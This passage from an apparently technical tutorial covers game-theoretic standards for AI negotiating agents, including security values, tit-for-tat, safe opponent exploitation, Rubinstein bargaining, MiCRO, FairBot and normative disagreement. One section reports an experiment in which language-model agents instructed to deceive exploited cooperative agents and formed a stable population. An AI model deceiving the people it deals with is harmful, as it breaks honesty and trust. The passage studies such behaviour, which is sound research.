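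The standard does rule out deals that are worse for the principal than no deal, which a conflict-averse agent might accept. If the agent dislikes failed talks as much as losing 4, it would rather sell the bicycle for 97 than not sell it, even though the sale leaves its principal 3 worse off. The evaluator should again use the principal's payoffs, and the designer can enforce the standard with a price floor of 100.

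A principal would much rather have a guarantee of the fair share, but no policy provides one. A counterpart that refuses every deal leaves the negotiator with 0, so the negotiator can't guarantee itself 5 out of 10, or even 0.01. We can promise 5 from a rule such as "accept only 5 or more" only if we assume that the counterpart won't act against its own interests.

### Four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma

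Repeated dealings give the negotiator more to work with, because it can respond to what the counterpart did before. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party chooses in every round whether to cooperate (say, to deliver goods of the agreed quality) or to defect. We write the negotiator's payoff first:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiator cooperates** | 3/3 | 0/5 |
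| **Negotiator defects** | 5/0 | 2/2 |

Suppose the parties play exactly four rounds. A negotiator can get at least 2 per round by always defecting, and a counterpart that always defects can keep it from getting more, so its security value is 8.

*Tit-for-tat* is the policy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the counterpart's previous move. Against a counterpart that always defects, it gets 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the others, for a total of 6, which is 2 less than its security value. The counterpart's best response is to cooperate for three rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer reply. This earns the counterpart 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14 and the negotiator 9. Full cooperation would have earned them 12 each, so tit-for-tat has a best-response gain of 2 measured against that benchmark.

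A negotiator that insists on its guaranteed 8 can't open by cooperating, because if the counterpart defects in every round, the negotiator can get at most 6. But it can cooperate after the counterpart has done so, for example by defecting in the first round and then copying the counterpart's previous move. Under this policy, each time the counterpart defects while the negotiator cooperates, there is a separate earlier round in which the counterpart cooperated while the negotiator defected. The negotiator's total is therefore never lower than the counterpart's. Their payoffs add up to at least 4 in every round, or 16 over the game, so the negotiator gets at least 8.

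| Negotiator's policy | Its worst result | Against a best response | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0/20 | 12/12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6 | 9/14 | 12/12 |
| Defect first, then copy | 8 | 11/11 | 8/8 |
| Always defect | 8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

If the counterpart adapts to "defect first, then copy", its best response is again to cooperate three times and then defect, which gives each side 11. The guarantee lowers the pair's total by only 2, from the 24 available to 22.

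The last column shows where the guarantee greatly reduces the payoff. Two negotiators that both guarantee themselves at least 8 will defect against each other in all four rounds, since cooperating first could leave either with less than 8, and they lose everything that cooperation would have added. If they could read each other's programs, each could cooperate on the condition that the other's program cooperates in return, an idea known as program equilibrium. Without that ability, a negotiator has to risk some of its security value to cooperate with others like itself.

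### Never earning less than the counterpart

Instead of a guaranteed fixed amount, a principal might settle for the agent not ending up with less than the counterpart. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, took up this idea after an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a simulated two-firm market. On average, people easily beat every program but one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round.

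Duersch and colleagues test this rule against a worst-case opponent that is infinitely patient, knows exactly what the imitator will do, and cares only about getting ahead of it. They call a rule *essentially unbeatable* if this opponent can never get further ahead in total than the largest payoff gap possible in one round. In our Prisoner's Dilemma that gap is 5. Tit-for-tat ends 5 behind both a constant defector (6 against 11) and the best response to tit-for-tat (9 against 14), and it would never be further behind even in a game of a thousand rounds. A counterpart that gains a lead of 5 by defecting has to give up that lead before it can gain another, because tit-for-tat keeps defecting until the counterpart cooperates.

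In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) consider symmetric two-player games, in which both sides have the same options and payoffs. They prove that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in exactly those games where we can give every action x a score f(x), such that a player choosing x against y comes out ahead by f(x) − f(y). Because tit-for-tat plays the counterpart's previous action, nearly all these scores cancel when we add up the rounds. The counterpart's total lead is the score of its latest action minus the score of tit-for-tat's first, which is never more than the largest lead possible in a single round. Every symmetric game with two actions per player has this structure. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't, so a counterpart can win every round by playing whatever beats its own last move.

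Bargaining doesn't have this structure either. Suppose the two parties divide 10 again and again, each naming a demand between 0 and 10. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get 0. Against a negotiator that copies its previous demand, the counterpart can cycle through demands of 7, 4 and 3:

| Counterpart's demand | Negotiator's demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
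| 7 | 3 | 3/7 |
| 4 | 7 | breakdown, 0/0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/3 |

In each three-round cycle, the counterpart gets 10 and the negotiator 7, so the negotiator falls behind by another 3 per cycle, without limit. But the counterpart gives up 5 per cycle to gain this lead, since demanding 5 in every round would have brought each side 15. The counterpart's demand in one round becomes the negotiator's demand in the next, so the counterpart's earnings in any two consecutive rounds total at most 10. A counterpart that wants only money therefore can't average more than 5 per round, apart from a one-off gain at the start. This means a negotiator can fall far behind its counterpart without being exploitable in the sense of the previous section.

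The rule of copying only a more successful counterpart does better by the relative standard. Duersch and colleagues show that no counterpart can build an unlimited lead over it in this bargaining game, as long as the number of possible demands is finite. If the imitator starts by demanding 3, a counterpart can demand 7 and get ahead by 4. From then on the imitator also demands 7, so the counterpart can get at most 3 per round. If it keeps demanding more, both sides get 0 in every round, and the imitator stays only 4 behind.

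Relative guarantees are easy to give in bargaining but weak, because a breakdown counts as a tie. The strategy "accept only 5 or more" never earns less than the counterpart, but it may earn nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, not being behind was worth at least 2 per round because even mutual defection gave the two sides a total of 4, whereas in bargaining there may be nothing to share. Comparing the two sides' gains also assumes that we can measure them on the same scale, which is often doubtful when a company negotiates with a customer.

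Imitation can also fail when there are more than two parties. Duersch and colleagues describe a three-firm market in which two sophisticated firms take turns luring an imitator into producing nothing, and profit without limit. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) identifies a class of games with more than two players in which a version of imitation remains unbeatable, and proves that it generally isn't unbeatable outside that class.

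### Partners, rivals and policies that are both

A negotiator that never earns less than its counterpart may be no good at cooperating. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, separate the two qualities. In terms of our payoffs:

- A *partner* gets 3 per round on average with a copy of itself. If the counterpart's defections push the partner below 3, the counterpart gets less than 3 as well.
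- A *rival* gets at least as much as the counterpart on average, whatever the counterpart does.

A partner has no best-response gain if the benchmark is full cooperation, since no counterpart can average more than 3 against it. This makes it a natural target for a negotiator meant to get along with others. However, no policy is a partner in the four-round game. A partner has to cooperate with its copy to the end, so a counterpart can imitate the copy for three rounds, then defect, and so average more than 3. A policy that opens by cooperating also cannot be a rival in a game of fixed length, because a constant defector will finish ahead of it.

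Partners become possible when neither side knows which round is the last. Suppose that after each round there is a chance d of another. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector gets 5 now and 2 in every later round, while a cooperator gets 3 in every round. Cooperation earns at least as much on average if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 2/3. At d = 2/3 a relationship lasts three rounds on average, so an uncertain ending can support cooperation in a relationship that is shorter than our four-round game. To be a rival as well, tit-for-tat needs a relationship that goes on forever, with distant rounds counting as much as near ones. Its deficit of at most 5 then disappears in the average.

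Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, characterise the partners among policies that react to the counterpart's last n moves. These partners can sustain cooperation even if the counterpart remembers more than n rounds, so a designer doesn't have to give an agent as much memory as the counterparts it might meet.

#### What mistakes do

So far, both parties have always done what they intended. Now suppose that each occasionally defects or cooperates by mistake. If two tit-for-tat negotiators are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting against each other until a second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. In the long run, they spend about a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns. Their average payoff is 2.5 instead of 3, however rare the mistakes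 are.

The obvious remedy is to forgive some defections. Suppose the negotiator always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates after a defection with probability q. A constant defector then averages

5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q,

which is less than 3 if q is below 1/3. The general condition in Murase and Baek gives the same threshold for these payoffs, so a negotiator that forgives fewer than a third of defections is a partner. But it isn't a rival, and it no longer secures 2 per round. At q = 0.3, a constant defector averages 2.9 and holds the negotiator to 1.4. Forgiveness is safe in the sense that nobody profits from abusing it, but a counterpart that abuses it anyway does real damage.

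Murase and Baek call a policy that is both partner and rival a *friendly rival*. Such a policy has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without being able to tell them apart. They checked every deterministic policy that remembers up to three rounds. None that remembers only the previous round is a friendly rival when mistakes occur. Eight of the 65,536 that remember two rounds are, as are about 7 trillion of those that remember three, or one in 2.6 million.

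They single out one of these, CAPRI, which they can describe in five rules:

1. Cooperate as long as both sides have been cooperating.
2. After defecting by mistake, accept the counterpart's punishment and keep cooperating.
3. If the counterpart breaks off cooperation, defect once, then return to cooperation if it has accepted this.
4. If both sides have been defecting and one of them cooperates, take the opportunity to restore cooperation.
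5. In all other cases, defect.

CAPRI distinguishes accidents from exploitation by what the counterpart does next. If the counterpart defected by accident and follows the same rules, CAPRI earns 0 and the counterpart 5 in that round, the payoffs reverse in the next, and then both cooperate again. Each side earns 5 over the two rounds instead of 6. If the counterpart keeps defecting, so does CAPRI. Murase and Baek point out that an agent could announce this policy publicly, because knowing it doesn't help anyone earn more than the agent, and the counterpart's best reply is to adopt it too.

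These guarantees hold for endless two-party relationships in which mistakes are very rare. CAPRI doesn't need exact payoffs, which helps a negotiator who is unsure what a deal is worth to the other side, but both parties do need to agree on what counts as defecting. A counterpart that demands 6 out of 10 may be greedy, may have made an error, or may believe that 6 is fair. Punishing it in the last case could start a long conflict. Even a conflict-averse agent has to carry out the punishment in the third rule. If it lets every defection pass, it is following the "always cooperate" policy in the table, which gets 0 in its worst case.

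### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In zero-sum games, the security value is the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy guarantees it. But this policy may be too cautious. In the penalty kick, a kicker who chooses each side with equal probability only breaks even against the goalkeeper who dives left 70% of the time. Always shooting right would win 0.4 per kick on average, but would lose 1 per kick if the goalkeeper noticed and always dived right.

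Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit weak opponents without giving up the guarantee. They had previously conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The idea is to keep a running balance of the *gifts* that the opponent has made, meaning the amounts it has lost through moves that are bad even against an equilibrium policy:

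1. The balance starts at 0, so the agent begins with a policy that secures the value of the game.
2. Before each round, the agent may choose any policy whose worst result is below the value of the game by no more than the current balance.
3. After the round, the agent works out what its policy earns on average against the opponent's move. It adds the excess over the value of the game to the balance, or subtracts the shortfall.

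The balance never falls below 0, so on average the agent gets at least the value of the game over any number of rounds.

Some weaknesses are not gifts. A goalkeeper who favours the left gives nothing to a cautious kicker who shoots left and right with equal probability, because that kicker does equally well against a dive to either side. If the goalkeeper sometimes stands still, a shot to either side scores on those kicks, so the same kicker wins 1 for certain and the balance rises to 1. The kicker can then risk one shot to the right without randomising, because the worst result is a loss of 1.

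The balance must exclude winnings that come from luck. Suppose a kicker starts by shooting left and right equally often, then risks whatever it wins. Half the time it wins 1, then shoots predictably and loses the 1 to a goalkeeper who notices the pattern. The other half of the time it loses 1 and keeps shooting evenly. Its average result is −0.5, even though it never risked more than it had won.

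#### Extensions and recent algorithms

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a game as large as full poker. Jeary and Turrini extend this work by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case result of the agent's initial approximate policy. The agent can then look for profit while keeping its original guarantee, even if that guarantee was imperfect.

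Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, address the risk that an agent is wrong about its opponent. Their agent collects statistical evidence of the opponent's mistakes and designs a policy to exploit them. Before using the policy, the agent computes how much a perfectly prepared opponent could win against it, and discards the policy if that amount exceeds a fixed budget. An error in the agent's model of the opponent can therefore reduce its winnings but can't break the guarantee. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for enough evidence to exploit an opponent fully. Mixing cautious and exploitative play based on the same evidence exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The budget applies to each hand, though, so the permitted loss grows with the number of hands, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance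 keeps the average total from falling below the guarantee. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar floor to the moves an agent makes purely to learn about its opponent.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) combines a safe policy with a no-regret learner. The agent starts by following the safe policy almost all the time, and doubles the learner's share whenever the evidence suggests that the safe policy is performing poorly. However many rounds the agent plays, its expected total loss compared with the safe policy is at most a small constant, and its average regret still shrinks towards zero. This guarantee holds even if the agent sees only the results of its own actions, provided the safe policy uses every action with at least some minimum probability. An earlier theorem rules out such a guarantee when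 the safe policy always takes the same action.

### Outside zero-sum games

The balance of gifts uses only the agent's own payoffs, so it also works in other games if we replace the value of the game with the security value. For example, an agent playing "defect first, then copy" gets 5 if the counterpart cooperates in the first round, 3 more than its guaranteed 2. Cooperating in the next round risks only 2 of that surplus.

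The guarantee protects an agent from exploitation in poker but not in negotiation. In the division of 10, an agent that accepts every offer meets its guarantee of 0 in every round, while the counterpart takes the whole surplus.

The method of Müller and colleagues has a similar limitation. Their result holds well beyond zero-sum games, but like ordinary regret, it does not account for how the counterpart would have responded to a different policy. An agent that learns to accept offers of 1 therefore easily passes the comparison with a safe policy, because the safe policy nearly always refuses those offers.

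In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a standard for games that aren't zero-sum. He argues that a maximin policy is far too conservative in such games, because it prepares for a counterpart that would hurt itself just to hurt the agent, while an equilibrium policy can do terribly if the counterpart isn't rational. In the version meant for designing one's own agent, the agent plays a best response to a counterpart that does whatever is worst for the agent with probability ε and otherwise plays its own best response. Ganzfried proves that a *safe equilibrium* always exists in games with finitely many options. Finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when ε is below 1.

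His example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Both get 0 if they both swerve, and each gets −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Going straight then earns 1 − 11p on average and swerving earns −p, so swerving is better when p is above 0.1. An agent that puts a probability ε of more than 0.1 on the other driver being hostile therefore always swerves, because a hostile driver would go straight. But a rational driver who expects this also goes straight, so the agent gets −1 every time.

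A conflict-averse negotiator does even worse in the division of 10. Suppose the agent values breakdown at −4 and refuses some offer. A hostile counterpart would make that offer, because breakdown is the agent's worst outcome. But refusing isn't the agent's best response, since it prefers any offer to −4. For every ε above 0, the agent must therefore accept every offer in a safe equilibrium, and a rational counterpart offers 0 and keeps all 10. An agent that values breakdown at 0, as its principal does, can hold out for 5 in a safe equilibrium, because the worst a hostile counterpart can do is leave it with 0 whether it accepts or refuses.

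## Requiring the negotiator's policy to be part of an equilibrium

If hostile counterparts are rare, a designer might settle for a policy that is stable against counterparts pursuing their own interests. The usual test of stability is whether the policy belongs to a Nash equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing only its own policy. In symbols, for a negotiator's policy π\* and a counterpart's policy σ\*:

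u_N(π\*, σ\*) ≥ u_N(π, σ\*) for every π, and u_C(π\*, σ\*) ≥ u_C(π\*, σ) for every σ.

A policy meets this standard if it is part of at least one equilibrium. The standard is demanding in two-player poker, because every equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one that has learned a different equilibrium. In bargaining, however, an equilibrium policy can be exploitable, and it can fail to reach any deal with a counterpart whose policy belongs to another equilibrium.

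### Every split is an equilibrium

Suppose the two parties again name their demands at the same time, and both get 0 if the demands add up to more than 10. As with acceptance thresholds in the ultimatum game, every exact split is then a Nash equilibrium, including the one that gives the negotiator 1 and the counterpart 9. If the counterpart demands 9, the negotiator gets 0 by demanding more than 1 and only lowers its own payoff by demanding less. If the negotiator demands 1, the counterpart can do no better than demand 9. Both parties demanding all 10 is also an equilibrium, because neither can get anything when the other demands everything.

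So every demand between 0 and 10 passes the test. An agent that always demands 1 passes, although a counterpart that knows this will take 9, which is 4 more than its fair share. Aversion to conflict makes almost no difference. If an agent values breakdown at −4 and its counterpart demands 10, the agent would rather demand 0 than 10. This removes the one equilibrium that ends in breakdown, but every exact split remains an equilibrium.

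The definition is weak because it only requires the policy to be part of "at least one" equilibrium. Whether demanding 1 is sensible depends on what the counterpart does, and the definition lets an evaluator assume whichever counterpart makes the policy look best.

### Refusals worth carrying out

Economists often exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats. A *subgame* is the rest of a negotiation from some point onwards. In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a concept due to Reinhard Selten, the two policies are in equilibrium in every subgame, including those the parties never expect to reach.

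In the ultimatum game, the equilibrium in which the negotiator accepts only 5 or more and the counterpart offers 5 is not subgame perfect. If the counterpart offered 3 instead, the negotiator would have to choose between 3 and 0, and a negotiator that cares only about money would take 3. Subgame perfection rules out such refusals, which leaves the counterpart with nearly everything, as we saw when choosing a benchmark.

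Subgame perfection therefore selects the most exploitable policy in the game and rules out the firm one. A conflict-averse agent easily satisfies subgame perfection, since an agent that values breakdown at −4 strictly prefers even an offer of 0.

The requirement is reasonable for predicting people, who can seldom bind themselves to turn down money. But a principal may be able to bind its agent. If the agent will run its policy as written, only the principal's choice of policy before the talks begin has to make sense. When the principal makes that choice, "accept only 5 or more" is better than "accept anything" against a counterpart that will know the policy and respond to it. For a designer, subgame perfection matters mainly when the agent is free to reconsider.

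### Taking turns to make offers

Subgame perfection gives much better results when the parties can make counteroffers. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Gatti (2010) presents in lecture slides on negotiation, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both agents prefer to agree sooner. Suppose each has a *discount factor* of 0.9, meaning a payoff one round later is worth 90% as much.

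Let x be the amount that the proposer keeps out of 10. The responder could refuse, become the proposer and get x a round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so

x = 10 − 0.9x, which gives x = 10/1.9 ≈ 5.26.

The responder gets 4.74. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Proposing first is worth about half a unit here, but nearly everything in the ultimatum game. A negotiator can now credibly refuse a low offer, because if it turns down 3, it can expect 5.26 in the next round.

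Aversion to conflict still lowers the negotiator's share. We can read the same 0.9 as the chance that talks continue after a refusal, with no loss of value from delay. If both sides value breakdown at 0, the figures stay the same. If the negotiator values it at −4, a refusal is worth 0.9x − 0.4 to it, where x is now what the negotiator gets when it proposes. In equilibrium it gets 3.37 as proposer and 2.63 as responder. As the risk that a refusal ends the talks shrinks, both numbers approach 3, the same negotiator's share under Nash's solution.

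Accepting 2.63 is therefore part of a subgame perfect equilibrium under the agent's own preferences. An evaluator who uses the principal's payoffs would find that accepting isn't a best response, because refusing is worth 0.9 × 3.37 = 3.03 to the principal.

Rubinstein's policy also relies on the counterpart playing the same equilibrium. If the counterpart insists on 60% of whatever is left in every round, the negotiator keeps refusing because it expects a better deal in the next round. When delay shrinks the surplus, five rounds of refusals reduce its value to only 5.9.

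### Conceding only as the counterpart does

Rubinstein's bargainers know each other's preferences, which real negotiators seldom do. Dave de Jonge's MiCRO strategy (2022), whose name is short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", does without this knowledge. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe how it works:

1. Before the talks, the agent ranks all possible agreements from best to worst for itself.
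2. On its turn, if it has not made more different offers than the counterpart, it proposes the next agreement on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers.
3. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the lowest offer it is currently willing to make.
4. It never proposes or accepts anything worse than its breakdown payoff.

Suppose two MiCRO agents divide 10 in whole units. The negotiator proposes 10/0, the counterpart 0/10, the negotiator 9/1, the counterpart 1/9, and so on until the negotiator proposes 5/5 and the counterpart accepts. If the counterpart instead repeats 2/8 forever, the negotiator concedes to 9/1 and then makes no further concessions. The talks fail, as they do for any firm policy that meets a stubborn counterpart.

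MiCRO is attractive for designing a conflict-averse agent because it uses only the ranking of agreements, so the agent's dislike of breakdown matters only in the last step. In the division of 10, where no agreement is worse than breakdown for either party, an agent that values breakdown at −4 concedes no faster than one that values it at 0.

#### When MiCRO is a best reply to itself

De Jonge proved that MiCRO is optimal among what he calls consistent strategies, under conditions that typically hold in the test problems of ANAC, a yearly competition for negotiating agents. Under these conditions, two MiCRO agents are in equilibrium if both are limited to consistent strategies.

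The division of 10 shows why the proof needs a restriction like this. Suppose the counterpart opens with 8/2. MiCRO refuses because it is about to ask for 9. The counterpart then offers 7/3, which MiCRO refuses because it is about to ask for 8, and so on down to 0/10. Each of these offers is new, so MiCRO concedes every time and ends up proposing 1/9, which the counterpart accepts. To get there, the counterpart has to refuse 8/2 when MiCRO proposes it, even though it opened with that deal. A designer could prevent this by having the agent stop conceding once the counterpart refuses a deal that it had previously offered.

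The result also depends on which agreements are possible, because MiCRO counts offers and ignores how much each one concedes. Suppose we add four wasteful agreements, which leave the negotiator with 0 and the counterpart with 9, 8, 7 or 6. The counterpart now has nine different offers worth at least 6 to it, while the negotiator still has only five worth that much to itself. Two MiCRO agents then settle on 3/7. The negotiator would do better to stop at 4/6 and repeat it, since the counterpart would make one more offer and then accept. MiCRO is therefore no longer a best reply to itself.

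MiCRO came 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition and 2nd of 15 in 2023. It can hardly take advantage of weak agents, so it scores lower in tournaments that include them. A later analysis of the 2022 entrants found that MiCRO nevertheless formed the best *empirical Nash equilibrium*, meaning an equilibrium in a game where only the submitted policies are available. An empirical equilibrium is useful evidence, but it guarantees nothing against a counterpart that nobody entered, such as the one that opens with 8/2.

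### Agents that read each other's code

A principal gains from binding its agent only if the counterpart can tell that the agent is bound. In a *program game*, each principal submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses a move. The two programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither principal could gain by submitting a different one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) credit this concept to Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

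Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. In a single round with the payoffs used earlier, two copies get 3 each. If one principal submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first principal gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching programs.

This works without repetition but is brittle, because one extra comment in the code makes the programs defect. Program equilibrium also excludes few outcomes. For example, the split 1/9 is a program equilibrium if the negotiator's program demands 1 when it faces one particular program and 10 otherwise, and that program demands 9 when it faces the negotiator's and 10 otherwise.

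#### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that choose their moves based on what the other program does instead of how its code is written. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Researchers in this field call a program with this property unexploitable.

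It is not obvious that two FairBots will cooperate, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The formal system can itself prove this conditional statement.
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
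4. So a proof of P exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots form an equilibrium. A principal who replaces its FairBot with a program that defects gets 2 instead of 3, because the other FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

FairBot also does well by the two standards in the previous sections. No counterpart can get more than 3 from it, so its best-response gain is 0 if the benchmark is mutual cooperation, and it never gets less than its security value of 2. It can cooperate with its own kind without risking any of that security value, which a negotiator that sees only past behaviour could not do. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a defect and looked for an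 equally robust program that would defect in this case, but a principal who only wants protection may not mind.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that two FairBots still cooperate when they consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that Duclaux and colleagues have since confirmed this kind of cooperation with a machine-checked proof.

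Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces the proof search with simulation. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation, which prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets 2.15 on average, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld's program averages 1.9 against this defector, slightly below its security value.

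FairBot and Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) is about this kind of compatibility. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program does, and Oesterheld's program copies FairBot's action, so Löb's theorem applies as before. This is encouraging for agents built by different people, but it depends on both programs using the same definition of cooperation.

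In bargaining, two programs that can read all of each other's code may still fail to reach a deal. Suppose the negotiator's program demands 5 if it can prove that the counterpart will demand at most 5, and otherwise demands 10. The counterpart's program demands 6 if it can prove that the negotiator will demand at most 4, and otherwise also demands 10. Each program would reach a deal with a partner designed for the same split. When they face each other, neither finds the proof it needs, so both demand 10 and both get 0.

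#### Language models in program games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

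They then had agents, all based on Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, each agent could inspect its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without exploiting or deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The other two groups exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first match, and later responded more to how the opponent had behaved.

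In a simulation where successful types spread through a population, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive ones. When agents instead played the *coin game*, where they move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff maximisers took over. So even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, being part of an equilibrium did not distinguish cooperative agents from deceptive ones.

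### When the parties have different ideas of a fair deal

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when agents whose policies belong to different equilibria meet. It imagined two companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on any rules. At the time, most research on cooperation between learning agents used games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate. The paper looked at games with several ways to cooperate, where the parties disagree about which is best.

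To describe the disagreement, they used *welfare functions*, which score an outcome by how good it is for the parties taken together. A utilitarian function adds up the payoffs, an egalitarian one looks at the smaller payoff, and Nash's multiplies the gains over breakdown. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. The negotiator's payoff comes first:

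| | Counterpart chooses Bach | Counterpart chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiator chooses Bach** | 4/1 | 0/0 |
| **Negotiator chooses Stravinsky** | 0/0 | 2/2 |

Both concerts are equilibria, but there are reasonable principles for choosing different outcomes. Bach is best under the utilitarian function because it has the larger total payoff, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is best under the egalitarian function because it gives the worse-off party more. Tossing a coin between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product.

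If the choice were between 15/10 and 1/11, two reasonable principals would probably agree, because no impartial welfare function ranks 1/11 higher. They would also agree in a symmetric game if they could toss a coin, and for the division of 10 we stipulated that 5/5 is fair. Agreement is harder in asymmetric games, where one side gains more from a deal or needs it more.

#### Training together and meeting strangers

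The experiments compared *self-play*, between agents that trained together, with *cross-play*, between agents that trained separately. Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. One, LOLA, makes an agent account for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The other, a form of tit-for-tat called amTFT, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, along with a punishment policy to use when the other agent stops cooperating.

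They ran both methods in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the coin game each have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the coin game, a player gets 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. The other two games were the repeated concert game and a new, asymmetric coin game, in which the players can collect some coins only together. Collecting coins together maximises the total payoff but benefits one player more. A fairer arrangement sometimes lets the other player take a coin alone.

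In the first two games, agents that had trained separately typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, cross-play was somewhat worse than self-play when both agents maximised the same welfare function, and much worse when they maximised different ones. In the asymmetric coin game, some amTFT agents also mistook behaviour that followed a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished it. An agent that did well with its training partner could therefore end up in a harmful conflict with a new partner that was trying to be fair.

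#### Flexible agents

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow more than one norm. They gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. If the agent detects that its counterpart is following another function in the set, it picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions.

Accepting more than one norm helped a lot. In one of the two roles in the asymmetric coin game, a utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian agent, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result under one of the welfare functions. It scored 0.12 with an agent that put more weight on equality, and 0.69 with a flexible agent that accepted both norms.

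But flexible agents are exploitable. An agent that accepts either norm, paired with one that accepts only equality, ends up following the equality norm every time. A counterpart that knows this has a reason to be inflexible. If we ignore the time that agents take to settle on a norm, the concert game gives the two principals these average payoffs:

| | Counterpart accepts both concerts | Counterpart accepts only Stravinsky |
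|---|---|---|
| **Negotiator accepts both concerts** | 3/1.5 | 2/2 |
| **Negotiator accepts only Bach** | 4/1 | 0/0 |

Each principal prefers an inflexible agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's is inflexible. Replacing the choice between norms with a choice between degrees of flexibility therefore still leaves two equilibria that the principals rank differently. A conflict-averse principal will probably choose a flexible agent, and then gets a payoff of 2 against a counterpart that expects this.

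The same trade-off appears in later research on other settings. DiGiovanni's agenda describes it for AIs that lock in their demands, and proposes safe Pareto improvements, which make failed bargaining less harmful without asking either side to demand less. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues encountered it when they extended MiCRO to three parties. In one version, an agent makes a new offer whenever it has made no more new offers than whichever other party has made the most. Two such agents keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third party waits for a deal that suits it. They therefore chose a version in which the agent compares itself with whichever other party has made the fewest new offers. This version beat the winners of three past ANAC competitions, but it lets one stubborn party hold up a deal for everyone.

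The experiments with language models do not resolve this problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the original coin game, the same two games in which Stastny and colleagues had found few problems. All their agents came from one model, so the results are weak evidence of how agents from rival companies would handle a disagreement about fairness.

### How much two equilibrium policies can lose

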